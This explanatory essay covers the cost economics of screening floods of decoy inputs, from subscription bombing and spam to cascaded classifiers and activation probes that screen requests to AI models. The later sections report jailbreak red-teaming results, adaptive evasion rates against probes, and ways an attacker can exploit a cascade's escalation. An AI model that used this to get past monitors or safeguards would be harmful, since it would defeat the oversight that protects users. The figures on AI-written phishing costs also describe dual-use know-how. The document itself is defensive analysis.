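# Screening floods of cheap suspicious inputs: attacker and defender costs in AI defense

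## How cheap decoys hide rare harmful inputs

Email providers, banks, network operators and AI companies all defend themselves partly by screening, which means deciding whether to let each incoming item through, block it or examine it further. An item may be an email, a software bug report, a request to an AI model or an alert about a computer's activity. Every check takes some time or money. A sender who can make items cheaply can therefore attack the screening itself by sending harmless items, called decoys, in bulk until the checkers fall behind or a harmful item becomes hard to spot among them.

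Most people who encounter such an attack do so in their email inbox. *Week 6* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a rise in reports of subscription bombing, in which the victim receives hundreds or thousands of sign-up confirmations within minutes from websites worldwide. Often the attacker has already broken into the victim's bank or shop account and made a transaction, and the flood hides the one warning from the bank or shop. HC3's *Defense and Mitigations from E-mail Bombing* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, lists the messages that attackers want to hide, including notices of sign-in attempts, changed contact details and online orders. *Subscription Bombing* (Payer and Wüest, 2026) recounts a 2024 case in which the victim searched through the emails and found a purchase confirmation for an iPhone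 that a fraudster had ordered.

Payer and Wüest also analyzed 24 attack waves, 46,970 emails in all, against European customers of the email security company xorlab in late 2024. The average wave brought 1,957 emails to an account that normally received fewer than ten an hour. Spam filters did little because every message was genuine, sent by a real company's server after someone typed the victim's address into a form. More than 70% of the emails carried the score that means "not spam". The NCSC cautions that stricter filtering would risk blocking real notifications too. It advises victims to search the pile for words such as "password", "payment" or "order". That helps, but two managers at one company received 77 and 49 account-reset emails in floods of about an hour each, so a search for "password" would probably have returned dozens of decoys.

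One attack service that Payer and Wüest examined charges as little as $1 per thousand emails, and they estimate that cleaning those up takes about 113 minutes, or $38 of work at $20 an hour. The $38 is only illustrative because it assumes that most emails take one second to delete and that unsubscribing from each of the rest takes 30 seconds.

It is less clear how often these floods hide a fraud. Neither of the two managers reported trouble with their accounts afterwards, and Payer and Wüest suspect that the attackers meant to follow up with a fake call from technical support. Other floods are plain harassment. The technique dates back to at least 1996, when a stockbroker received 25,000 emails. *Untraceable Email Cluster Bombs* (2003) traced the weakness to web forms that could not verify whose address a visitor had entered. In 2016 attackers used the same weakness against US government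 inboxes and, according to HC3, left many of them unusable for days.

### Measuring a screener

A few terms help describe how well a screener works. Suppose a mail filter handles 1,000 messages, 10 of them harmful, and flags 48 as suspicious, of which 8 are harmful and 40 are harmless. The base rate is the share of incoming items that are harmful, here 1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter fails to flag, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 40 of 990, or about 4%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 8 of 48, or about 17%.

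People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision. A filter that wrongly flags only 4% of harmless mail sounds accurate, but if harmful mail is rare, five out of six of its flags can be wrong.

The same terms apply to very different streams. In subscription bombing, the buried message is an honest one from the victim's own bank, but it counts as the harmful item because missing it does the damage. With AI systems, the screener is often a monitor, a program (frequently an AI model itself) that screens the requests the system receives or the actions it takes. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such monitors, scores them on miss rate and on false positives, which it calls false alarms. One reason it gives for counting false alarms is that too many can overwhelm the people who oversee the system.

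### Four kinds of volume attack

Attackers can flood a system with inputs for four purposes, which need different defenses: to raise false alarms, to make harmful inputs rarer in the sample that defenders check, to repeat an attack until it works, or to send items that take a lot of resources to process.

In a false-alarm flood, the attacker makes the decoys look suspicious on purpose. The classic targets are intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in and alert an operator. In March 2001 the FBI's cybercrime division warned of a tool called Stick that could disable these detectors by flooding them with traffic. Krebs (2001), in *Intrusion Detection Systems*, reported that its makers, the group 8th Port, described it as a stress test and did not plan to release it. Within days one vendor had written two fixes, according to a news report that security curmudgeon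 (2001) reposted in *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'*. A similar tool, Snot, appeared the same year.

*Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) describes three effects of a flood of decoys. It can fill the detector's storage. It can trigger alerts faster than the detector can issue them, so that the detector loses some or stops working. It can also produce so many false alerts that the real ones no longer stand out to the analyst. Better hardware relieves the first two problems, but the paper notes that a human operator is much harder to scale up. *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing* (Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer, 2003) adds that an "alert storm" desensitizes administrators, an effect that may outlast the flood. Later work, such as *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu,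 2021), models the exhausted operator mathematically.

Causing false alarms can itself be the goal of an attack. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make an AI system's safety filter reject legitimate users' requests. The attacker wants to deny those users the service, so nothing harmful has to get past the filter.

Dilution instead uses decoys that look as innocent as possible. It targets defenders who cannot check everything and so inspect a random sample. If reviewers read 1,000 of 10,000 items and one item is harmful, they have a 10% chance of finding it. If an attacker adds 90,000 innocuous items and reviewers still read 1,000, the chance falls to 1%, even though the screener raises no extra flags. Reviewers who always read a tenth of the stream keep their 10% chance but have to read ten times as much. Subscription bombing works mostly by diluting the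 owner's attention, though the password resets also cause some false alarms.

An attacker who makes repeated attempts needs no decoys, because every item is a real attack and only one has to succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which makes the chance of at least one success about 60% over 90 tries. A screen with a low miss rate per item can therefore still give poor protection against a persistent sender.

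The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally promising, but often they are not. VentureBeat reported figures that the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026 on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. The model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. When it operated a computer through the graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts near-certain success after 25 attempts, but the measured success rate after 200 was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The most likely explanation is that some attacks almost never work, however often the attacker repeats them, while others work quickly. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts. Repetition helps the attacker very little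 when the chance of success per try is close to zero.

An attacker may need only a few items to exhaust the defender if each one takes a lot of work to process. AI models are vulnerable to this because the length of their output, and of the reasoning that precedes it, depends on the input. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites one attack that made reasoning models produce six to seven times as much text as ordinary requests do, and another that reportedly slowed a service's responses by a factor of more than 250. The larger figure deserves some suspicion because, as the survey notes, when an attack drives a model to its output limit, the factor mostly reflects how high the operator set that limit compared with a normal answer, and the operator can lower the limit.

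A reviewer with 11,000 flags to clear has the same amount of work whether or not an attacker caused them. AI-written vulnerability reports burdened the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, much as a deliberate flood would have. Ordinary growth in the number of inputs can have the same effect.

Past measurements are less useful for predicting a flood when it is deliberate. If ordinary traffic doubles, the number of false positives should roughly double, and a defender can plan for that. An attacker chooses decoys for their effect on the screener and also chooses when to send them. In Payer and Wüest's data, half of the waves came on a Friday, 80% began in the morning, and none came between 10pm and 7am.

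### The base-rate problem

Even without an attacker, a screener that looks for something rare will raise mostly false alarms. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the standard statement of this problem in computer security. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and forget that what it tests for is rare.

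Suppose a stream has a million items a day, 10 of them harmful, and the screener catches 99% of the harmful items with a false positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day it flags 9.9 harmful items and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Precision is 9.9 divided by about 1,010, or just under 1%, so reviewers open roughly a hundred flagged items for each harmful one they find.

In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false positive rate f:

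precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is tiny as well.

If an attacker now adds 10,000 decoys, built so that the screener flags every one, the stream grows by 1%, which nobody watching total volume would notice. The queue of flags grows elevenfold, to about 11,010, and precision falls to about 0.09%, or one harmful item in about 1,100 flags.

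Tuning the filter does not undo this. Suppose the defender cuts the false positive rate on ordinary traffic tenfold, to 0.01%, without missing more attacks. Precision would rise from 1% to 9% without decoys, but only from 0.09% to about 0.1% with decoys that still trip the filter. A false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how the filter will handle decoys, which are designed to be flagged.

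Axelsson's example is a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms are real. At one false alarm per 1,000, about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concludes that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms, and the same arithmetic applies to any stream in which harm is this rare. He also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers write more log records while intrusions probably do not increase at the same pace.

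Axelsson was more tentative about how people would react. He thought operators would learn to ignore a detector long before its precision fell to 2%, perhaps when half its alarms were false. But he had no experiments on intrusion detection to draw on, only studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. He also cited security lore from 1948 that a burglar should test an alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

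The same arithmetic applies to today's AI monitors. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor to find runs where an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools, failed without producing an error. The monitor's threshold lets it flag 10% of good runs. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that actually failed, is 25% if 5% of all runs fail, but 6% if only 1% fail. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

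Their main test set also shows how a benchmark can hide the problem. Of its 660 runs, 596 were failures, a base rate of 90%. An AI model asked to judge the runs called 99% of them failures. Such a judge is right about nine times in ten on that set, even though it ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance. Readers of a precision figure therefore need to know the base rate behind it, so they can recompute the figure for the base rate of the real stream.

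### The argument that volume must win

Taken together, these facts make the defender's position look hopeless. If the reviewers in the example can check 2,000 flagged items a day, they clear all 1,010 on an ordinary day but only 18% of the queue on the day of the decoys. If they choose items at random and let the rest through, they find about two of the ten harmful items flagged by the filter. The defender can double the staff, but the attacker can then bring the share checked back down to 18% with another 11,000 decoys. As long as a decoy costs less than a check, the attacker keeps the advantage in every round.

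The argument rests on six premises:

1. An item costs less to make than to check.
2. The defender must check every item.
3. No cheap test can tell decoys from the items that deserve attention.
4. A failed item costs its sender nothing beyond the price of making it.
5. Review capacity is fixed, at least for as long as the flood lasts.
6. Whatever the defender does not check gets through.

The people who run a pipeline can test whether each of these premises holds for it. They can time their checks, estimate what the attacker spends on each item, try fast filters on realistic decoys, find out what a rejected sender loses, and look up what their system does with items that nobody has checked yet. A premise that holds for an email inbox may not hold for a company that knows who its senders are.

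## Measuring what each side pays

The argument that volume must win starts from the premise that an item costs less to make than to check. The cost ratio expresses this as a number, dividing the defender's cost of checking one more item by the attacker's cost of sending it. Payer and Wüest roughly estimate the ratio for subscription bombing at about 38.

When defenders time their own checks, they should include some items built to be slow to check, and they should also count the cost of wages and computing. The attacker's costs are harder to estimate because attackers do not publish accounts. Defenders can look up what attack services charge, or build the attack themselves and record what they spend, as several research teams have done with phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password).

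### Which costs to count

Marginal cost is the cost of one more item, while average cost is the total divided by the number of items. Suppose a review team costs $5,000 a day and can check 100 items. At full load, the average cost is $50. On a day with only 60 items, checking a 61st adds no cost because the reviewers are already paid for the day. Once the team is full, each decoy it reviews displaces another item, and the marginal cost is the damage that item might do. If one item in 100 is harmful and each miss costs $20,000, that cost averages $200. An attacker who adds decoys on the 60-item day therefore gains nothing until the 41st.

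Cost per item also differs from cost per success. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) estimates that advertising by post costs about $12 per response, at $250 per thousand letters and a response rate of 2.15%. Bulk email cost under $80 per million at the time, thousands of times less per message. But the spam campaign in the study made so few sales that, at that price, delivery would have cost almost $1,000 per sale.

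Money can also be the wrong unit. If each review takes an expert half an hour, 100 reviews a day would occupy six or seven experts full time. A thousand a day would need more than 60, and nobody can hire and train that many while a flood is under way. Each check is therefore worth recording in minutes of the scarcest staff's time as well as in dollars.

### A test from missile defense

On February 20, 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave a speech in Philadelphia titled "On the Road to a More Stable Peace". The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech describes his plan for both superpowers to cut their nuclear weapons and rely more on defenses against them. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) recounts his conditions for missile defenses, which had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition meant that an extra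 unit of defense had to cost less than the extra offense needed to overcome it, because otherwise the other side could just build more missiles.

For screening, the test compares the price of one more decoy with what the defender must spend to restore the same level of protection. A defender who checks everything must spend the cost of one more check, so the defense passes if a check costs less than a decoy, which means a cost ratio below 1. Manual clean-up after subscription bombing has a ratio of 38, so it fails by a wide margin.

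A defender who fails the test can still hold out against an attacker with little money. At a ratio of 38, an attacker with $100 can force at most $3,800 of checking, which a bank can easily pay. Nitze was thinking about two superpowers that could each afford a long arms race, and the test matters most when the attacker has a large budget or can keep going for a long time.

### The dilution formula

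Most defenders do not check everything. Suppose a day's stream contains one harmful item and N decoys, and reviewers have time to check K items, which they choose at random. Every item is equally likely to be among those K, so the chance that reviewers open the harmful one is

K / (N + 1)

as long as K is no larger than N + 1. To push this chance down to some level p, the attacker needs K/p − 1 decoys. To hold it at p, the defender has to add p reviews for every extra decoy.

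If an item costs one cent to send and $50 to review, the cost ratio is 5,000. With K = 100, the defender spends $5,000 a day on reviews.

| Decoys | Attacker's cost | Chance that reviewers open the harmful item | Cost of reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | $1 | 100% | $5,000 |
| 999 | $10 | 10% | $50,000 |
| 9,999 | $100 | 1% | $500,000 |
| 99,999 | $1,000 | 0.1% | $5,000,000 |

A defender who settles for a 10% chance has to add only a tenth of a review for each extra decoy, but that still means spending $5 to offset one cent. To pass the marginal-cost test at this level, the defender would have to cut the cost of a review to 10 cents or raise the cost of an item to $5.

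Whether 10% is good enough depends on what happens to an attacker who is caught. Suppose an attacker sends one harmful item a day for 30 days. If reviewers have a 10% chance of opening each item, they have a 96% chance of opening at least one. If they have a 1% chance of opening each item, that falls to 26%. Catching the attacker once helps a lot if the defender then closes an account that the attacker cannot easily replace, and much less if the attacker can open another for free.

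The formula depends on several assumptions, and each main defense works by making one of them false. The last column of this table uses the example with 9,999 decoys.

| Assumption | Defense that breaks it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers choose at random from the whole stream | Cheap filters ahead of the reviewers | If a filter clears 95% of the decoys and keeps the harmful item, the chance rises from 1% to 20% |
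| Every item needs its own verdict | Judging senders or batches | If the 10,000 items come from 50 accounts, reviewers have 50 decisions to make |
| An item costs one cent to send | A price of entry, such as a fee or deposit | At $1 per item, the flood costs $10,000 instead of $100 |
| Only the defender has to check anything | Planting decoys for the attacker to find | An automated attacker also pays for checks, for instance to test software flaws that turn out not to exist |
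| Items that nobody reviews get through | Holding unchecked items back | The harmful item does no damage while it waits, but honest items wait too |

The formula also holds only if a reviewer who opens the harmful item recognizes it. If tired reviewers recognize only 70% of harmful items, the chance of catching this one falls from 1% to 0.7%.

### The economics of spam

Spam is unusually well measured because researchers watched a campaign from the inside. In 2008 Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. They changed the links in some of the messages it was already sending to point to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days they followed 347.6 million emails that advertised an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of these emails, the copied site received 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something,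 which is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails.

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million emails. A campaign makes money if its success rate times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of sending one message, so when sending costs almost nothing, almost any success rate is enough. Kanich and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that spam could stay profitable with one response per million messages. Storm's pharmacy campaign kept running with one sale per 12 million messages.

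The campaign could not have made a profit at the retail price of just under $80 per million emails, because delivery would have cost about ten times what the campaign took in. The pharmacy probably also kept about half of each sale, so delivery would have to be about 20 times cheaper for an outside customer to profit. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves, using hijacked computers. Their main expense would then have been labor, which the researchers estimate at roughly two or three good programmers.

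Such a business has very little room for higher costs. If the spammers kept half the revenue, they earned about $3.93 per million emails. An extra cost of a thousandth of a cent per email comes to $10 per million, more than twice that income. At one cent each, the 347.6 million emails would have cost about $3.5 million to send and earned the spammers less than $1,400. Proposals for email postage and proof of work (making the sender's computer do a time-consuming calculation) rely on this arithmetic. Filtering reduces the same margin by lowering the number of sales per email sent. If filters stop half of the spam that used to get through, the spammer needs twice as many emails for each sale.

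These numbers come from one campaign with only 28 sales, and Kanich and colleagues warn other researchers against applying their rates elsewhere. The exact break-even price is therefore less reliable than the general point that senders who depend on enormous volume and tiny success rates are very sensitive to the cost per message.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The victims' losses were therefore about 100 times the senders' revenue. This figure differs from the cost ratio because it compares yearly totals and sets costs against revenue. But senders cannot spend more than they take in for long, so defenders probably paid at least $100 for every dollar spent on sending spam. Rao and Reiley add that the $20 billion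 would have been much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology.

### What AI has done to the price

AI saves bulk spammers little writing, since one text can serve millions of recipients. It saves far more work in spear phishing, where attackers tailor each email to its target, because a person used to have to do all the research and writing.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, measured the cost of generating personalized phishing emails in an experiment with about 7,700 people at a university. Their program searched the web for each email address, then used language models to summarize what it found about the person and write an email based on the summary. For 4,010 recipients, they spent $20 on searches and estimated the cost of renting a graphics processor at about $100, for a total of about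 3 cents per email. Writing 100 personalized emails by hand took them nearly 12 hours, or about seven minutes each.

The automated emails got 10.0% of recipients to click, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing and 24.2% for personalized emails written by people. Each click cost about 30 cents with AI and took about half an hour of skilled work without it. The university's commercial spam filter flagged one of 3,949 emails.

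Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found a smaller gap between AI and people. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts both drew clicks from 54% of recipients, while ordinary spam drew 12%. This study had only 101 participants, split into four groups, so its percentages are much less certain. But Czybik and colleagues used small models that they could run themselves, and they regard their click rates as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. The evidence does not settle whether AI matches a skilled human phisher, but both studies found that AI is far cheaper.

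Estimates of the price of a spear-phishing email depend on what the researchers count. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports $0.002 to $0.004 per email, which covers only the model's fee for writing it. Fees were already low in 2023, when *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* reported less than a cent per email with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. The quality of the emails has changed more since then. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the preprint of the Heiding study, the researchers judged that 71% of the AI-written emails needed no changes, up from 25% a year before.

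The preprint also models the phisher's income. It assumes that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful fraud, a rate borrowed from legitimate online marketing, and that each fraud yields $136. An attacker on the average Russian wage would then make $2 an hour less by writing expert emails by hand than by working an ordinary job, but about $95 an hour more with full automation. Both assumptions are shaky, and the model leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. Under the same assumptions, each automated email earns about $1.72 on average, or 32 cents at the lower click rate that Czybik and colleagues measured. An extra charge of one cent per email, which would have ruined Storm, would therefore probably have little effect on these attackers.

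### How the measurement goes wrong

A price of a few cents per email leaves out the attacker's fixed costs. The preprint estimates that building the phishing tool took 260 hours of an engineer's time, worth $16,120. Spread over 1,000 emails, that adds $16 to each one, and spread over a million it adds less than 2 cents. For an attacker on Russian wages, the tool pays for itself after about 10,200 targets, though this ranges from 2,900 to 54,100 depending on the share of clicks that lead to fraud. An organization with 500 employees is therefore too small to justify building a tool just to attack it, but it could still be worth attacking with an existing tool.

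Defenders can also raise an attacker's fixed costs. A change that breaks the attacker's tool forces someone to repair it, even if the price per email stays the same. This tactic is becoming less effective, since engineers with current coding agents would probably need far fewer than 260 hours. It is even less effective when attackers rent a tool, because many customers then share the cost of building it.

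Another common mistake is to count computing but not staff. The preprint's figure of four cents per email covers only model fees. Its economic model adds a minute of the attacker's time and a cent for web domains, because spam filters block domains that send too much. The minute costs 9 cents at the average Russian wage and 58 cents at the average American one, so the full marginal cost is between 14 and 63 cents, or roughly 4 to 16 times the model fees. Defenders make the same mistake when they quote the price of an automated check and leave out the cost of the people who deal with its flags.

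Finally, a cost ratio goes out of date as AI lowers costs on both sides. The table below roughly illustrates this with the preprint's figures for an attacker on Russian wages and a defender on American ones. It assumes a person needs one minute to check an email. For the AI check, it assumes a short email of 300 tokens (the word fragments that models read) at $10 per million tokens, a price that *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* lists.

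| Who writes and who checks | Attacker's cost per email | Defender's cost per check | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes, a person checks | $3.11 | $0.58 | 0.2 |
| AI writes, a person checks | $0.14 | $0.58 | 4 |
| AI writes, AI checks | $0.14 | $0.003 | 0.02 |

When people wrote spear-phishing emails by hand, each one cost more to write than to check. With AI, an email now costs less to write than it does to have a person check it. Using AI to check emails could make checking cheaper than writing again.

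The AI checker's false positives limit how far the ratio falls, because a person has to review each one. In the preprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, caught about 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a checker that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still make no errors on 18 such emails about one time in 20. At that rate, checking a legitimate email would cost about 9 cents on average, nearly all of it for human time, and the ratio would be about 0.6 instead of 0.02.

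## Filtering in stages, from cheap checks to expensive ones

An AI check can cost a fraction of a cent, while a minute of a person's time costs dozens of cents, so defenders want people to see only the few items that cheaper checks cannot settle. They can do this with a cascade, in which a cheap check sees every item and escalates only the doubtful ones to a costlier check, which may escalate those it still doubts to a person. AI companies use cascades to screen for adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to get a model to do something it should refuse, such as helping to build a weapon.

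Volumes can shrink quickly from one stage to the next. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a two-day test of a cascade that looks for intrusions in computer logs. Each day, 422,509 events set off 4,732 signals from simple detectors. The system merged related signals and sent 85 alerts to a language model, which kept 22 to 26 of them. Another 21 signals, which were rare and severe, skipped the model. Analysts saw 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false. The detectors cost a hundredth of a cent a day to run. The language model cost 7 to 76 cents a day, depending on the model, even though it received only about one alert for every 5,000 events.

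### The two-threshold rule

The cheap check gives each request a score that rises with how harmful the request looks. The defender sets two thresholds, allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the costlier check. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use this rule to screen requests to Google's Gemini models. Moving the thresholds closer together saves money because fewer requests go to the costlier check.

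Some cascades have no upper threshold, so the first stage can let a request through or escalate it but cannot block it. A false positive there triggers one extra check instead of turning away a customer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first stage can therefore flag requests liberally, which allows a smaller and weaker model to run it.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which a second stage raises precision. Of 1,000 items, 50 are harmful. The first stage catches 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 30% of the 950 harmless ones, so it flags 45 harmful items and 285 harmless ones, a precision of 14%. The second stage checks those 330 items, catching 85% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. This leaves about 38 harmful and 29 harmless items flagged, a precision of 57%.

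The price is a higher miss rate. The first stage missed 5 harmful items and the second missed about 7 more, so the cascade misses nearly a quarter of them. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the two stages, f₁ and f₂ are their false positive rates, and the stages make their errors independently, then for a cascade in which only the second stage can block:

miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

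The second stage's independence from the first matters a great deal, because if it repeats all of the first stage's errors, precision stays at 14%. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently worded prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. It recommends a second stage that uses a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake.

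### Activation probes

A first stage needs the least extra computation when it reuses calculations the AI model already performs. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. A high total means the text resembles the examples labeled harmful.

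Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models to compare how much computation two kinds of check need. A linear probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that scores an answer as the model writes it has to do so before the answer is complete, and a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to deal with this. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. They also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it would not learn to flag harmless openings. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and both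 together reduced it the most.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic trained its original constitutional classifiers on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, these classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published the successor in January 2026, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

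The researchers first replaced separate checks on requests and answers with one classifier that reads each answer together with its request. This made the system harder to break but cost 50% more. They then added a first-stage classifier, about a third as expensive, that escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Costs fell by a factor of 5.4, though a factor of 3 came from using a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier. In the final design, a linear probe checks all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score combines the two, with a 55% weight on the probe. This helps because the errors of a probe and a classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

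| Design | Relative computing cost | Production traffic flagged | Attack attempts | High-risk weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

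The paper's headline saving of 40 times compares the final design with the most expensive one in the table. The saving is still about 29 times compared with the separate checks that came before. The flag rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the system ran without blocking anything. The paper contrasts this rate with the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the two intermediate designs flagged slightly less than the final one. On a service with ten million requests a day, 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day.

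Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Nobody found a method that produced answers to all eight test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, succeeded on more than five of the eight, which meets the table's threshold for a high-risk weakness.

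These counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would find one weakness or none almost half the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different models, and the payment rules and test questions changed over time. Results also depend on who does the testing. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

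### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

In a January 2026 paper, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to screen requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to screen because legitimate security work looks similar. They scored each method on a weighted average of its false positive and miss rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the classifier, had an error of 2.04%, while the probe they chose had an error of 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

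A cascade of the two did better than either alone, and the error was lowest when the language model saw about 8% of inputs. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade costing about 1/50 as much as the language model still made fewer errors than it did. That figure probably describes a setting with less escalation, since running the language model on 8% of inputs, if they were of average length, would cost about 1/12 as much as running it on all of them. Escalating more than about 8% made the results worse, so a more expensive check does not necessarily improve on a cheap one that is already confident. However, the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

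The probes could fail on inputs that differed from their training data. After training on short prompts, a simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The chosen design, which looks for the most suspicious stretch of text, missed 3%. A defender therefore has to test a probe on every kind of input the service accepts.

Deliberate evasion remains the main weakness. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attackers, who adjust their requests to the defense. The chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed about 9% of ordinary short attacks. On a set of automatically generated evasions, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. In a cascade, an attack that the probe confidently lets through never reaches Flash. An attacker with unlimited retries can keep looking for such an attack,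 unless the operator tracks repeated attempts from one account.

### Production systems in late 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was using the same design against cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A trained language model and the probe's score then jointly determine whether to block it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two tiers for biology, with a fast classifier that only determines whether the content is about biology. A topic filter like this is simple, but it also escalates harmless questions, so its escalation rate depends on how often users ask about the topic.

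Outside testers hired by Anthropic had little success against Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it did get one by also using a second, less capable model. A separate automated attack by Gray Swan got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Anthropic concludes that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

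Some companies are willing to spend a lot of compute on screening for certain risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company monitors all of the model's external tool use for misbehavior by the model itself, "with significant compute cost".

### Sizing the second stage

The cost per request of a two-stage cascade is the cost of the first check plus the escalation rate times the cost of the second. Suppose the second check costs one unit and the first costs a third of that, as in Anthropic's two-classifier cascade.

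| Escalation rate | Cost per request | First stage's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 77% |
| 50% | 0.83 | 40% |
| 100% | 1.33 | 25% |

When the first stage escalates 10% of requests, it accounts for most of the cost, so an engineer would look for savings there first. But an attacker can raise the escalation rate by choosing requests that the first stage can't classify confidently. Above 67% escalation, the cascade costs more than sending every request straight to the second stage.

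Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and escalates 100,000 of them to a second stage. An attacker adds another 100,000, all built to be escalated. Total traffic grows by 10% and total cost by 31%, but the load on the second stage doubles. The second stage therefore needs enough capacity for hostile traffic, which is hard to estimate from an average day. A defender can estimate it by running realistic decoys through the first stage and counting how many are escalated. The defender also has to decide in advance what happens to requests that the second stage cannot reach in time.

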